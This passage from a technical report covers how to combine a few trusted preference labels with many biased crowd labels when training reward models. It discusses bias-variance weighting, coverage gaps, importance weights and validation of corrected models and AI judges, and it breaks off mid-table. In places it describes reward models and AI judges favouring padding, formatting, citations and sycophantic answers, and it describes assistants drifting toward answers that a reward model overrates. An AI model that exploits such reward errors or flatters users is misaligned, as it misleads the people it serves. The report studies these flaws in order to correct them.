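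B is the bias of the crowdsourced labels, measured as the size of the difference between the average gradients that the crowdsourced and trusted labels would produce. The batch contains n trusted pairs. The trusted gradients have variance σ², the crowdsourced gradients have variance σ_f², and C is the covariance between the two gradients on the same pair. S = σ² − C²/σ_f² is the variance in the trusted gradients that the crowdsourced ones cannot explain, so S/n is the squared standard error of the best unbiased correction.

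The same formulas work for a simple average. In the running example, B² is 100 squared points and S/n is 1.9, so a is 0.98 and the estimate rises from 53.5% to 53.7%. Allowing some bias in the estimate hardly changes it because the crowd's bias is much larger than the random error. If the crowd's bias were 1.4 points, equal to the standard error, a would be 0.5.

In training, however, n counts only the trusted pairs in one batch. With 32 of them, S/n is 60 and a falls to 0.63. A crude reward model that gives every longer answer the same lead would then keep 3.7 points of the crowd's 10-point bias. Much of the random error would average out over many batches, but the bias would push the model in the same direction in every batch. The best setting for a single step can therefore give the crowd too much weight over a whole training run. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee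 leaves some lasting bias and describe a variant in which it gradually disappears.

### Results of ABC-Align

The experiments compare ABC-Align with training on trusted labels alone, with simply pooling all the labels, and with PP-SSL, an earlier method that tunes an unbiased correction during training. For the reward-model tests, the researchers took about 80,000 existing preference pairs, kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of them, and reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the rest at random. They trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model.

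ABC-Align was the most accurate in every combination. With 1% trusted labels (about 780 pairs) and 20% of the other labels reversed, it predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone.

The results were similar when the researchers used DPO to train all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter assistant on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the cheap labels reversed. With 5% trusted labels, ABC-Align reached 72%, against 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for trusted labels alone. Six times as many trusted labels, used alone, gave 68%. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, the model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% with 5% trusted rewards and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points more than with PP-SSL.

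Like the Debiased DPO experiments, these tests reversed labels at random, so they provide little evidence about a crowd that prefers long or flattering responses. Another test took its cheap labels from other models, with 5% of the labels trusted. Frankel and colleagues report that the first of these models disagreed with people mainly over particular response styles, such as verbosity and formatting.

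| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | Trusted only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B reward model** | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| **Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model** | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| **GPT-2-large reward model** | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| **Untrained scoring layer** | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align beat the alternatives each time, but the gain in the last row is hard to explain. An untrained scoring layer agrees with people no more often than chance, yet using its labels raised accuracy by 5 points. The labels may have helped for some reason other than the information in them, such as by keeping the model from fitting the trusted pairs too closely. That could also explain why the second source helped more than the first, which agreed with people more often. DeDPO reports a similarly odd result in its experiments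 with image models.

Accepting bias also explains only part of ABC-Align's advantage over PP-SSL. In a reward-model test with fixed settings, the best biased mixture scored about 69% and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align scored about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%. PP-SSL therefore lost about 3 points to poor tuning, more than the 2 points between the best fixed mixtures.

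### Estimating the bias from the same few labels

A developer needs to know the crowd's bias to set a, but may have only the trusted labels to estimate it from, and those were too few to begin with. With 100 double-labelled pairs and a true bias of 10 points, the standard error of the measured bias is 5 points, so the measurement will usually fall between 0 and 20. The formula for a leaves 43% of the crowd's bias in the result if the measured bias is 5 points, 8% if it is 15, and all of it if it is 0.

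The cost of this uncertainty is easiest to calculate for a simple average of the two sources. Elliott and Haviland suggest estimating the bias as the difference between the two samples' averages. With 100 trusted labels, 100,000 crowd votes and normally distributed errors, the typical error (root mean squared error, in points) is:

| True bias | Trusted labels only | Average, bias known | Average, bias estimated |
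|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| **5** | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| **10** | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| **15** | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Using the crowd helps only when its bias is below about 7 points. With 1,000 trusted labels, that threshold falls to about 2.3 points. In the running example, estimating the bias this way turns the gain of 25 trusted labels into a loss of about 70. Mani and colleagues cite earlier research in which methods that combine biased and unbiased estimates also do badly when the bias is on the order of 1/√n.

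Noise also inflates the measured size of a bias. Even if the crowd had no bias, 100 trusted pairs would typically show one of about 5 points in either direction. ABC-Align corrects for this by dividing the trusted pairs into two halves, measuring the bias in each, and multiplying the results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product equals the squared bias on average. But with 100 pairs, each half's estimate has a standard error of 7 points. If the true bias is 10 points, there is a 14% chance that the two estimates have opposite signs, which makes the product negative. The version that Frankel and colleagues use for reinforcement learning then sets the bias to zero, which gives the crowd all the weight.

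In their reward-model and DPO experiments, they instead adjust a and b gradually over many batches, which smooths out some of this noise. This can't remove the error in the trusted set, because every batch draws on the same trusted pairs. Even so, in a simulation with only 50 trusted pairs and 5,000 crowdsourced ones, ABC-Align was close to or better than the best alternative at every level of bias tested. A noisy estimate is therefore not always harmful, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will be harmful for its own crowd.

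One precaution is to use the upper end of the bias estimate's confidence interval instead of the estimate. With 100 pairs and a measured bias of 10 points, the upper end is 20, and using it leaves only 5% of the crowd's bias in the result. This gives up most of the possible gain to protect against a large mistake. Tuning only λ is safer still, because a poor choice of λ increases random error but does not shift the estimate toward the crowd.

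### What the weight does to people's influence

Changing λ doesn't change the target, because the estimate is still of what the trusted raters would say. Lowering the parameter a moves the target partway back to the crowd's judgments. If the two groups differ because crowd raters didn't read the answers, this only makes the estimate less accurate. If they differ in values, it gives the crowd back some of the influence that the developer had decided to give the trusted raters.

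The formula can also distribute that influence unevenly. Suppose the crowd is biased by 10 points in two languages, but the developer has 1,000 trusted pairs in one and 50 in the other. If the formula sets *a* separately for each language, 2% of the crowd's bias remains in the first and 28% in the second. Speakers of the second language would be left with much more of the crowd's bias, only because the developer collected fewer trusted labels from them.

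Mean squared error penalises a lasting bias toward the crowd no more than a random error of the same size. A developer may reasonably consider the bias worse, because it always favours the crowd, while random error could favour either side. When the trusted raters are doctors and the crowd likes reassuring but unsafe advice, a noisier reward model may be preferable to one that consistently favours reassurance.

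A developer can therefore set a separate minimum for *a* for each kind of prompt before training. It could require *a* = 1 where the gap between the groups persisted after the crowd had more time and information, and use the formula's value where the gap mostly came from carelessness. The developer should also report the value of *a* used in training, because a model described as corrected to expert judgment may still keep a third of the gap between the crowd and the experts.

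## When the two samples cover different people, prompts or responses

A trusted set can correct the crowd's labels only on the kinds of pairs it contains. If all the trusted labels are for English prompts, a developer can't learn how biased the crowd is on Portuguese prompts by tuning the weight of each source.

### The overlap condition

The target consists of people, prompts and responses, and every kind of case in it must have some chance of appearing in the trusted set. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity.

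A lopsided sample can still meet the condition. If Portuguese speakers make up 20% of the target but only 1% of the trusted set, each of their labels gets a weight of 20, and the result is noisy but usable. If the trusted set has no Portuguese speakers, the weight would be 20% divided by zero, and there are no labels to apply it to. Weighting software may not flag this. A developer who weights the trusted labels only by age will match the target's age mix exactly, but with English speakers over 65 used to represent Portuguese speakers over 65.

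Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study the similar problem of using records made under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. If the old rule never took some action, weighting would need infinite weights. A model that predicts the results must extrapolate to cases it has never seen, and the data can't show whether its predictions there are correct. Doubly robust estimation needs overlap for the same reasons. According to *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018), survey researchers have paid too little attention to people with no chance of entering a volunteer sample.

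A formula in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), a study of Uruguay's 2023 census, shows how much damage a gap does:

bias = missing share × (average among those counted − average among those missed)

If a sample misses 5% of the population, and those people differ from the rest by 40 points on average, the error is 2 points whatever the sample size. Missing 20% who differ by 10 points produces the same error. In Uruguay, most of the people the census missed were in vulnerable groups, so they differed greatly from the people it counted.

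### Missing people

Households without internet access cannot take part in a web survey. According to Schonlau and Couper's *Options for Conducting Web Surveys* (2017), some organisations that run randomly recruited web panels give offline households a computer and an internet connection, and others post them paper questionnaires. In Germany's GESIS panel, 38% of respondents answered offline.

A developer without Portuguese-speaking trusted raters has to hire some. If it translated the prompts and answers for its English-speaking raters instead, the trusted set would cover the Portuguese prompts but still contain no judgments from Portuguese speakers. The English-speaking raters could check whether an answer about tax is correct, but not whether the original sounds rude to a Brazilian.

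Applying a correction to a group missing from the trusted set can also do harm. Suppose the crowd prefers the longer answer 64% of the time in both English and Portuguese. In English this is 10 points too high, but in Portuguese it is right, perhaps because the shorter Portuguese answers tend to leave out something useful. Subtracting 10 points everywhere would correct the English rate but make the Portuguese rate 10 points too low.

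### Missing prompts

The overall estimate of bias can be nearly right even when the trusted set is missing a type of prompt. In an earlier example, medical prompts made up 10% of the crowd set, and the crowd's bias toward length was 19 points on those prompts and 9 points elsewhere. A trusted set without medical prompts would show a bias of 9 points. The overall estimate would be only 1 point off, but the correction for medical prompts would be 10 points too small. The STEM set in the Arena experiments has the opposite gap. It covers only science, mathematics and code, so it provides no evidence about condolence messages.

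Now suppose that the trusted set in the running example covers only 70% of the prompt mix, because nobody collected trusted labels for medical or coding prompts. The crowd prefers the longer answer 64% of the time in both parts. On the covered prompts the corrected figure is 54%, which contributes 0.7 × 54 = 37.8 points to the overall estimate. The other 30% contributes an amount that depends on what the developer is willing to assume:

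| Assumption about the uncovered prompts | Trusted rate there | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **The crowd's bias is 10 points, as elsewhere** | 54% | 54% |
| **The crowd's bias is at most 20 points in either direction** | 44% to 84% | 51% to 63% |
| **None** | 0% to 100% | 38% to 68% |

The range in the last row is an example of Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. It contains the crowd's 64%, so without any assumption the developer can't rule out that the crowd is right on average. The 20-point limit is just tight enough to rule that out.

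These ranges don't include random error, which would widen them by about 2 points at each end with 1,000 trusted pairs. More trusted labels on the covered prompts would reduce the random error but would not narrow the ranges themselves.

The 20-point limit needs a justification. A developer who sets it to the largest bias measured on any covered kind of prompt could set it too low, because the bias on medical prompts may be larger. Khan and colleagues instead limit how quickly the result can change as cases become less similar. For example, suppose the trusted set covers only pairs in which one answer is at most twice as long as the other, and the crowd's bias is 10 points when it is exactly twice as long. If each further doubling can change the bias by at most 10 points, the bias must be between 0 and 20 points when one answer is four times as long, and between −10 and 30 when it is eight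 times as long.

In two partly simulated examples, this method gave Khan and colleagues narrower ranges than they could get without it. The limit on the rate of change and the choice of features that define similarity are still assumptions, but the developer can try several limits and show how strong an assumption the conclusion requires.

### Answers from an older model

A trusted set can include the right people and prompts but consist of answers that an older model wrote. Debiased DPO, which subtracts an AI judge's estimated error from the training loss, uses density-ratio weights to adjust for this. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight is:

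w = (P_new(A) / P_old(A)) × (P_new(B) / P_old(B))

P_old(A) is the probability that the model behind the human-labelled pairs would write answer A to that prompt, and P_new(A) is the same probability for the model behind the AI-labelled pairs. If the new model is five times as likely to write each answer, the pair counts 25 times.

For a simple example, suppose that answers are either lists or plain prose. The old model writes lists 10% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, so the ratio is 5 for a list and 0.56 for prose. Suppose also that the crowd's bias toward length is stronger when lists are involved:

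| Pair | Share of old model's pairs | Weight | Share after weighting | Crowd's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two lists** | 1% | 25 | 25% | 40 points |
| **One list** | 18% | 2.8 | 50% | 16 points |
| **No list** | 81% | 0.31 | 25% | 8 points |

The crowd's average bias is about 10 points on the old model's answers and 20 on the new model's. The weights recover the second figure without any new labels, but they make the estimate less precise. About ten of the 1,000 trusted pairs contain two lists, and those ten carry a quarter of the total weight. By the usual formula for uneven weights, the effective sample size is only about 130.

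The weights can't help with kinds of lists that the old model never wrote. In theory there are none, because a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion won't turn up among 1,000 trusted pairs, so the condition can fail in the data even when it holds in theory.

The tests by Xia and colleagues provide no evidence about how well the weights work, because both sets of answers came from the same source and every weight was 1. Their theory also covers the case where the developer must estimate the old model's probabilities, as may happen with a public dataset. Errors in the estimated weights then add to the assistant's shortfall, but they add less when the AI judge rarely disagrees with people.

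### Long answers and clipped weights

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so small differences multiply. If the new model gives every token a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the ratio of the new probability to the old is about 7 for a 100-token answer and 380 for a 300-token answer. A pair's weight is the product of the ratios for its two answers, so a pair of 300-token answers gets a weight of about 145,000. If the token probabilities are 2% lower instead, the weight is about 0.000005.

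*VESPO* (2026), which deals with training on answers from earlier versions of a model, notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length, which makes the plain method impractical. One common fix is to average the ratios over the tokens instead of multiplying them. In the example, every answer then gets a ratio of 1.02, although the correct ratio is 1.2 for 10 tokens and 380 for 300. Averaging therefore removes most of the adjustment along with the huge weights.

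Another fix is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit with the limit itself. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that practical systems often do this to stop a few samples from dominating, though it introduces bias. In the list example, capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size from about 130 to about 370. It also lowers the estimated bias from 20 points to 15, even after the developer rescales the weights to restore their original total. The missing 5 points come from the pairs of lists, where the crowd is least reliable. Xia and colleagues clip the weights in their second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, but their proofs assume that the true weights already lie within the limits, so the guarantees don't account for the error from clipping.

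Density-ratio weights also don't adjust for a different mix of prompts. Each ratio compares how likely two models are to give an answer to the same prompt, regardless of how often users send that prompt. The weights would not correct the earlier sample with too many medical pairs, because every density ratio is 1 when both models write identical answers. The developer has to multiply each density ratio by a separate prompt weight. The product varies more than either weight alone, so the effective sample size usually falls further.

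### When the crowd lacks a group

A group missing from the crowd set is easier to deal with than one missing from the trusted set. Suppose the crowd set contains no votes from people over 65, who make up 20% of the target, but 200 of the 1,000 trusted labels come from them. The developer can correct the crowd's labels for the other 80% and use the trusted labels alone for the over-65s. The combined estimate is unbiased, but the estimate for the over-65s has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a reward model has only 200 pairs to learn their preferences from.

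A group that is rare in the crowd sample is a less serious problem than one that is missing from it. In a simulation in *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024), one method that predicts people's answers from their recorded features gave good results when members of some groups had only a small chance of joining the volunteer sample. The overlap condition, which fails when a group has no chance of joining, still held in that simulation.

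Survey researchers often face a related difficulty with rare populations, because a random sample covers everyone but includes too few of the people they want to study. In *Blending of Probability and Non-Probability Samples*, Robbins, Ghosh-Dastidar and Ramchand (2019) studied unpaid caregivers of Americans who had served in the military after 11 September 2001. A random-sample panel screened 28,164 people and found 72 such caregivers. A charity for wounded veterans provided another 281, but 69% of these cared for someone with a service-related brain injury and 94% were women, compared with 16% and 48% in the random sample.

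The researchers tried two ways of weighting the combined data. Disjoint weighting makes each sample represent the whole population separately and then averages them, so both samples must cover everyone. Simultaneous weighting treats them as one sample and gives each person a weight of:

1 / (d + q)

Here d is a person's chance of entering the random sample and q is their chance of entering the volunteer sample. If the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000, the person gets a weight of 200. Someone with the same d but no chance of being in the charity's database gets a weight of 1,000, because only the random sample can represent people like them. Simultaneous weighting therefore works even when the volunteers don't cover the whole population.

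The weights used features such as the veteran's injuries and whether the caregiver lived with the veteran. The caregivers' average depression score was 7.1 in the random sample and 9.5 in the charity's. Simultaneous weighting gave an average of 7.7 and reduced the standard error from 0.81 to 0.58, so adding the 281 volunteers helped about as much as adding roughly 70 random respondents would have.

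Disjoint weighting was less precise, but it allows a useful test. If the weights have removed the differences between the samples, both should give similar answers to questions that the weights did not use. The samples differed significantly on 23 of 31 such questions before weighting and on none afterward. That is encouraging, but with only 72 people in the random sample, the test could miss quite large differences. The researchers also tried to calibrate each sample separately to the same population totals, but the algorithm found no solution, probably because the samples were too different. Such a failure is a warning sign of poor overlap.

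Schonlau and Couper describe a similar study of families with children aged three to five. Such families are expensive to find by random phone calls, so the researchers added families from a marketing company's list. For 38 of 41 results, the combined sample had a lower mean squared error than a phone sample using the whole budget would have had. Schonlau and Couper think researchers use such combinations too rarely, but they warn that an analyst could drop selected volunteers to make the measured bias look smaller.

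A developer could use the same approach to learn what blind users want from an assistant. It would start with the few blind users in a random sample of its users, recruit more through an organisation for blind people, and ask both groups the same background questions, such as how they use a screen reader. It should set its rules for excluding raters before seeing their labels.

### Answers that neither group judged

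Even if both samples cover everything at the start, training can create a new gap in coverage. The developer trains the assistant to earn high scores from the corrected reward model, so the assistant starts to write answers unlike those that the crowd and the trusted raters compared. The reward model must extrapolate to score these answers. Training favours whichever answers score highest, including those that the reward model overrates.

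*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on the original answers don't solve this problem. Even with unlimited data, a reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere will end up with the best fit to the answers it was trained on, and a different fit would be better for the new answers. In the paper's simple two-dimensional example, the true quality of the trained system's output rose and then fell.

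Their remedy is to pause training at intervals and retrain the reward model on the original labels, using the same kind of two-answer weight as Debiased DPO. Pairs count for more if the current assistant would be more likely to write them. The training penalty then keeps the assistant close to its latest version instead of the original one. They tested the method on summaries of forum posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The assistant's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. On short chatbot prompts, the same model improved only from 21.3% to 24.5%.

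The weights may contribute little to the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. Because the weights can have high variance, they flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 25 into 1.003 and a weight of a million into 1.014, which leaves almost no adjustment. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Changing the penalty's reference point without retraining the reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain.

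*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the assistant's current answers, and reports faster training and better results. But if the assistant has picked up a habit that appeared in none of the judged answers, such as ending every reply with a compliment, neither method can learn from the old labels whether people like it, so someone has to judge the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new human judgments because they are slow and expensive, but a developer who needs only a few hundred trusted labels per round may find the cost acceptable.

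### Finding the gaps

A developer can look for gaps by training a classifier to tell trusted pairs from target pairs. If it gets equal numbers of each and is right only about half the time on new examples, the two sets are alike in the features it can use. If it is right 95% of the time, they hardly overlap in at least one respect. Reading the target pairs that the classifier identifies most confidently can show whether the difference is trivial, such as a date format, or an entire missing subject. The classifier's probabilities also provide approximate weights for the trusted pairs. A trusted pair that the classifier gives a 96% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.96/0.04, or 24.

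The developer should also check the largest weights and calculate the effective sample size for each language, subject and group of users, because the overall effective sample size can be adequate even when the figure for one language is only three.

These checks can miss the worst gaps because they use only the weights on pairs in the trusted set. In the list example, a trusted set of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of including no pair in which both responses are lists. When that happens, the largest weight is only 2.8 and the effective sample size is typically about 39, compared with about 13 when the sample has the expected one pair of lists. The effective sample size is larger because a quarter of the target is missing from the trusted set. The developer can detect this from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.75 here. The developer can also count how many pairs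 in the target have no similar pair in the trusted set.

### Filling or reporting them

The best remedy is usually to collect trusted labels where the trusted set has none. In the running example, labeling 100 random pairs from the uncovered 30% of prompts would measure the crowd's bias there with a standard error of 5 points. Because those prompts are only 30% of the mix, the overall estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. That is more precise than the range of 51% to 63%, and it requires no assumption about how biased the crowd could be on medical or coding prompts.

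If the developer can't collect new labels, it can report 54% for the covered prompts only. It can also publish the range for the full mix, along with the assumption used to calculate it.

A reward model is harder to handle because it has to score every answer, including answers to prompts the trusted set doesn't cover. Leaving the crowd's labels uncorrected on those prompts assumes that the crowd has no bias there, while applying the correction from the covered prompts assumes that the bias is the same. The developer can train one version at each end of the plausible range of trusted rates and compare the resulting assistants. At trusted rates of 44% and 84%, the crude reward model scores longer answers 0.24 lower and 1.66 higher than shorter ones, respectively, on the uncovered prompts, so one assistant would learn to be slightly briefer and the other much wordier. If the two behave very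 differently on medical questions, the developer shouldn't describe either as corrected for medical use.

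## Checking a correction before relying on it

A developer needs to test a corrected reward model before training an assistant with it, and then test the assistant too. It should also write down in advance which results would stop a release. This makes it harder to discount a warning, as OpenAI did when it let favourable user metrics outweigh its expert testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, and it discourages repeating a test until it passes. Jha set such rules before comparing AI judges with experts and crowdworkers, and reports that one judge missed the threshold in a first run and met it only with twice as many pairs.

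### Splitting the trusted data

The developer should split the trusted pairs at random into three parts, using one to estimate the correction, another to choose settings such as the weight on the crowd's labels, and the last for a single final test.

Checking a correction on the same pairs used to estimate it makes the correction look better than it is. In the running example, if the developer subtracts the 10-point bias measured on the 1,000 double-labelled pairs and then checks those same pairs, the measured bias will be exactly zero. It would also be zero with only ten pairs, even though the estimate would then typically be off by 16 points. On 500 fresh pairs, a sound correction from the 1,000 pairs would typically leave a measured bias of about 2.7 points by chance, so 8 points would be a warning.

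Choosing settings by their accuracy on trusted pairs also makes the chosen version look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a reward model on the same 200 trusted pairs, and each version would predict 70% of trusted verdicts in the long run. Each measured accuracy will typically be off by about 3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 76% on the test but average 70% on new pairs. Versions trained on similar data make similar errors, so the drop is usually smaller in practice.

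Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same part of the data split, or the reward model may do well on the test because it was trained on the same prompts. A final test with 500 pairs measures accuracy to within about 4 points. If the developer changes the model after seeing the result, the next final test needs new pairs.

### A second trusted panel

Even a perfect split can't reveal a habit that the trusted raters share, because the same people labelled all three parts. To look for such a habit, the developer can recruit a second panel through a different supplier, with different trainers, and ask it the same question about some of the same pairs.

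Suppose the second panel prefers the longer answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% for the first panel and 63% for the crowd. By the second panel's standard, the crowd's bias is 2 points, so most of the 10-point correction reflects the first panel's weaker preference for long answers. If both panels judge the same 300 pairs and disagree on about a quarter of them, the 8-point gap between the panels has a margin of error of about 6 points.

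The panels' averages could match even if they disagreed about individual pairs, so the developer should compare those verdicts too. Experts often disagree with one another, which lowers agreement between any two panels. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, adjust for this by dividing the agreement between two groups by the agreement within them:

adjusted agreement = κ between groups / √(κ within group 1 × κ within group 2)

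Here κ is kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, and each group needs at least two raters per pair. An invented example shows how to read the result:

| Groups | κ within each | κ between them | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First and second panels** | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| **First panel and crowd** | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Here the two panels apply nearly the same standard, which differs from the crowd's. If the panels' adjusted agreement were also about 0.5, the correction would impose one panel's habits.

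Real panels can disagree with each other that much. Jha also examined MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same pairs. On the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, nearly as often as the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref (9.2%). The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer could reasonably have chosen either MT-Bench group as its trusted panel.

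A panel of AI judges is cheaper but less independent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three more language models relabel 2,400 answers that one model had already labelled. The new labels preserved the preferred answer in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. The choice of model therefore mattered little, but all four could share the same mistakes.

### Cases with known answers

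Some pairs have a correct verdict that doesn't depend on any panel:

| Pair | Expected verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Two identical answers** | Tie, or an even split | Preference for the first or second position |
| **An answer and a padded copy** | Tie, or the original | Preference for length |
| **A full answer and a truncated copy** | The full answer | Too strong a penalty on length |
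| **A correct and an incorrect fact** | The correct answer | Poor knowledge, or attention to style |

A reward model that scores each answer separately always gives identical texts the same score, so the first test is useful only for raters and for AI judges that compare two answers.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models, most of them released in 2025 or earlier, on pairs like the first three. The order of the answers hardly affected the models' choices. On 50 padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. All five models chose the full answer over a truncated copy at least 88% of the time. The padded and truncated pairs are most useful together, because a correction that simply penalizes length would pass the test on padded pairs but fail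 the one on truncated pairs.

Pairs that differ only in formatting are harder to mark. Four of the five models chose text with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. On the same pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted text 57% of the time on average. The developer should therefore ask its trusted raters about such pairs instead of assuming that the right answer is a tie.

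Known answers exist only for questions that someone can settle. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that unrepresentative reference labels will systematically miss errors. A reward model that passes every factual test may still misjudge condolence messages.

### Real differences that a correction erases

A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass a test for preferences between identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each identical-answer test with a test of whether the judge can choose the better of two different answers. The study used 102 tasks from a public benchmark and two judges, each with a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither judge ever preferred one identical copy to the other with either prompt. But the strict prompt lowered the share of correct choices from 82% to 59% for one judge and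 from 87% to 79% for the other.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examines this side effect in more detail. AI judges often favour answers that display citations, even when the citations add nothing. On 200 pairs of answers with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Zhao, Wang and Chen then tried five increasingly strict prompts, from a plain request for a preference to an instruction to declare a tie unless the substance differed.

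They also built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two people independently judged the other answer better in 91 of the 100. The judges' results on these pairs were:

| Judge | Better answer chosen, second-strictest prompt | Better answer chosen, strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 71.5% | 11% |
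| **DeepSeek V4-Flash** | 79% | 15% |

GPT-5.5 fell from 100% with the plain prompt to 2% with the strictest. Almost all the lost verdicts became ties, so the judges had not gone back to favouring citations. The strictest prompt was a stress test, but the second-strictest resembles instructions that developers might use. On pairs where one answer was simply wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time. A developer who tested only equivalent answers and obvious errors would have concluded that the strict prompts worked.

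A tie was the right verdict on the equivalent pairs and a reasonable one on another 100 pairs whose differences were so slight that people mostly called them ties. A rising share of ties is therefore a fault only where the trusted raters see a real difference.

Zhao and colleagues recovered 96.5% to 100% of the correct verdicts with a two-step method. A model first summarises each answer in a standard form that keeps the reasoning and removes the citation display. The judge then compares the summaries. The method costs five to six times as much as a single judgment. The standard form also records missing evidence, so the model that writes the summaries may do part of the judging.

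The final test of a correction should therefore include pairs with a moderate quality gap that both trusted panels confirm. A reward model rarely produces exact ties, so the developer should check how far the better answer outscores the worse one, as well as the model's accuracy. If the correction shrinks that margin from 1.1 to 0.1, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but training will hardly push the assistant toward the better answer.

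### Results by group and topic

A judge can pass overall and still fail badly on one type of task. In a further test with 485 tasks, Usami and colleagues found a judge that met their 75% threshold overall with the strict prompt. On the 154 tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 38% of the time, counting ties as misses. To reach 75% overall, it must have been right on more than 90% of the rest.

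The developer should report accuracy, remaining bias and the number of trusted pairs separately for each language, topic and group of raters, alongside the coverage diagnostics. Small groups can produce poor results by chance, so a poor result from 40 pairs is a reason to collect more labels before changing the model. The developer should also check which pairs are difficult rather than guess, because Jha found that experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref disagreed about as often when the two models being compared differed greatly in quality as when they were closely matched.

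### Finding and removing specific biases

Known-answer tests only catch biases that somebody thought to test for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose plain-language explanations of why a reward model scored one answer above another. A proposal passes if adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. Even the best version's proposals passed only 48% of the time, so a plausible explanation still needs to be tested.

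The method used 50 pairs to identify six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The trusted raters should review such a list because some of the features on it may be legitimate. For example, a confidence range makes an answer better if it is justified, but is a trick if it is invented.

To remove the biases, the researchers added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. They also trained a comparison model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on a benchmark of superficially attractive answers and, in the last two columns, on a test of general judgment:

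| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data | General test, before | General test, targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FsfairX** | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| **RM-Mistral-7B** | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 63.5% | 62.2% |
| **Skywork V2 1.7B** | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 70.3% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain, so a developer who didn't measure this separately would have overestimated the effect of the targeted method. Developers should compare any correction with a model that used the same trusted labels in the simplest way. The Skywork model got slightly worse at rejecting sycophantic answers, from 79.5% to 77.1%, even though its overall score rose.

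BiasReducer edits a reward model without retraining it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the last layer, a list of weights, w, that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. For a feature such as length, they find the direction, C, in which the representation moves as the feature increases, and subtract part of the weights along it:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

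At λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. For each feature, the researchers choose the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. That limit directly guards against erasing real differences, but only the kinds found in the held-out pairs. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores, without preference labels, to select which edits to apply.

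On three benchmarks designed to expose such biases, the edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8%, and from 67.0% to 73.9%. The second result is still no better than guessing. On a benchmark where style and quality conflict, a model can score higher just by giving style less weight, so these gains are weak evidence of improvement on ordinary prompts.

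### Testing the trained assistant

A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Liu and colleagues used one of the five reward models, before and after editing, to train two small assistants. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the assistants' answers:

| Assistant | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
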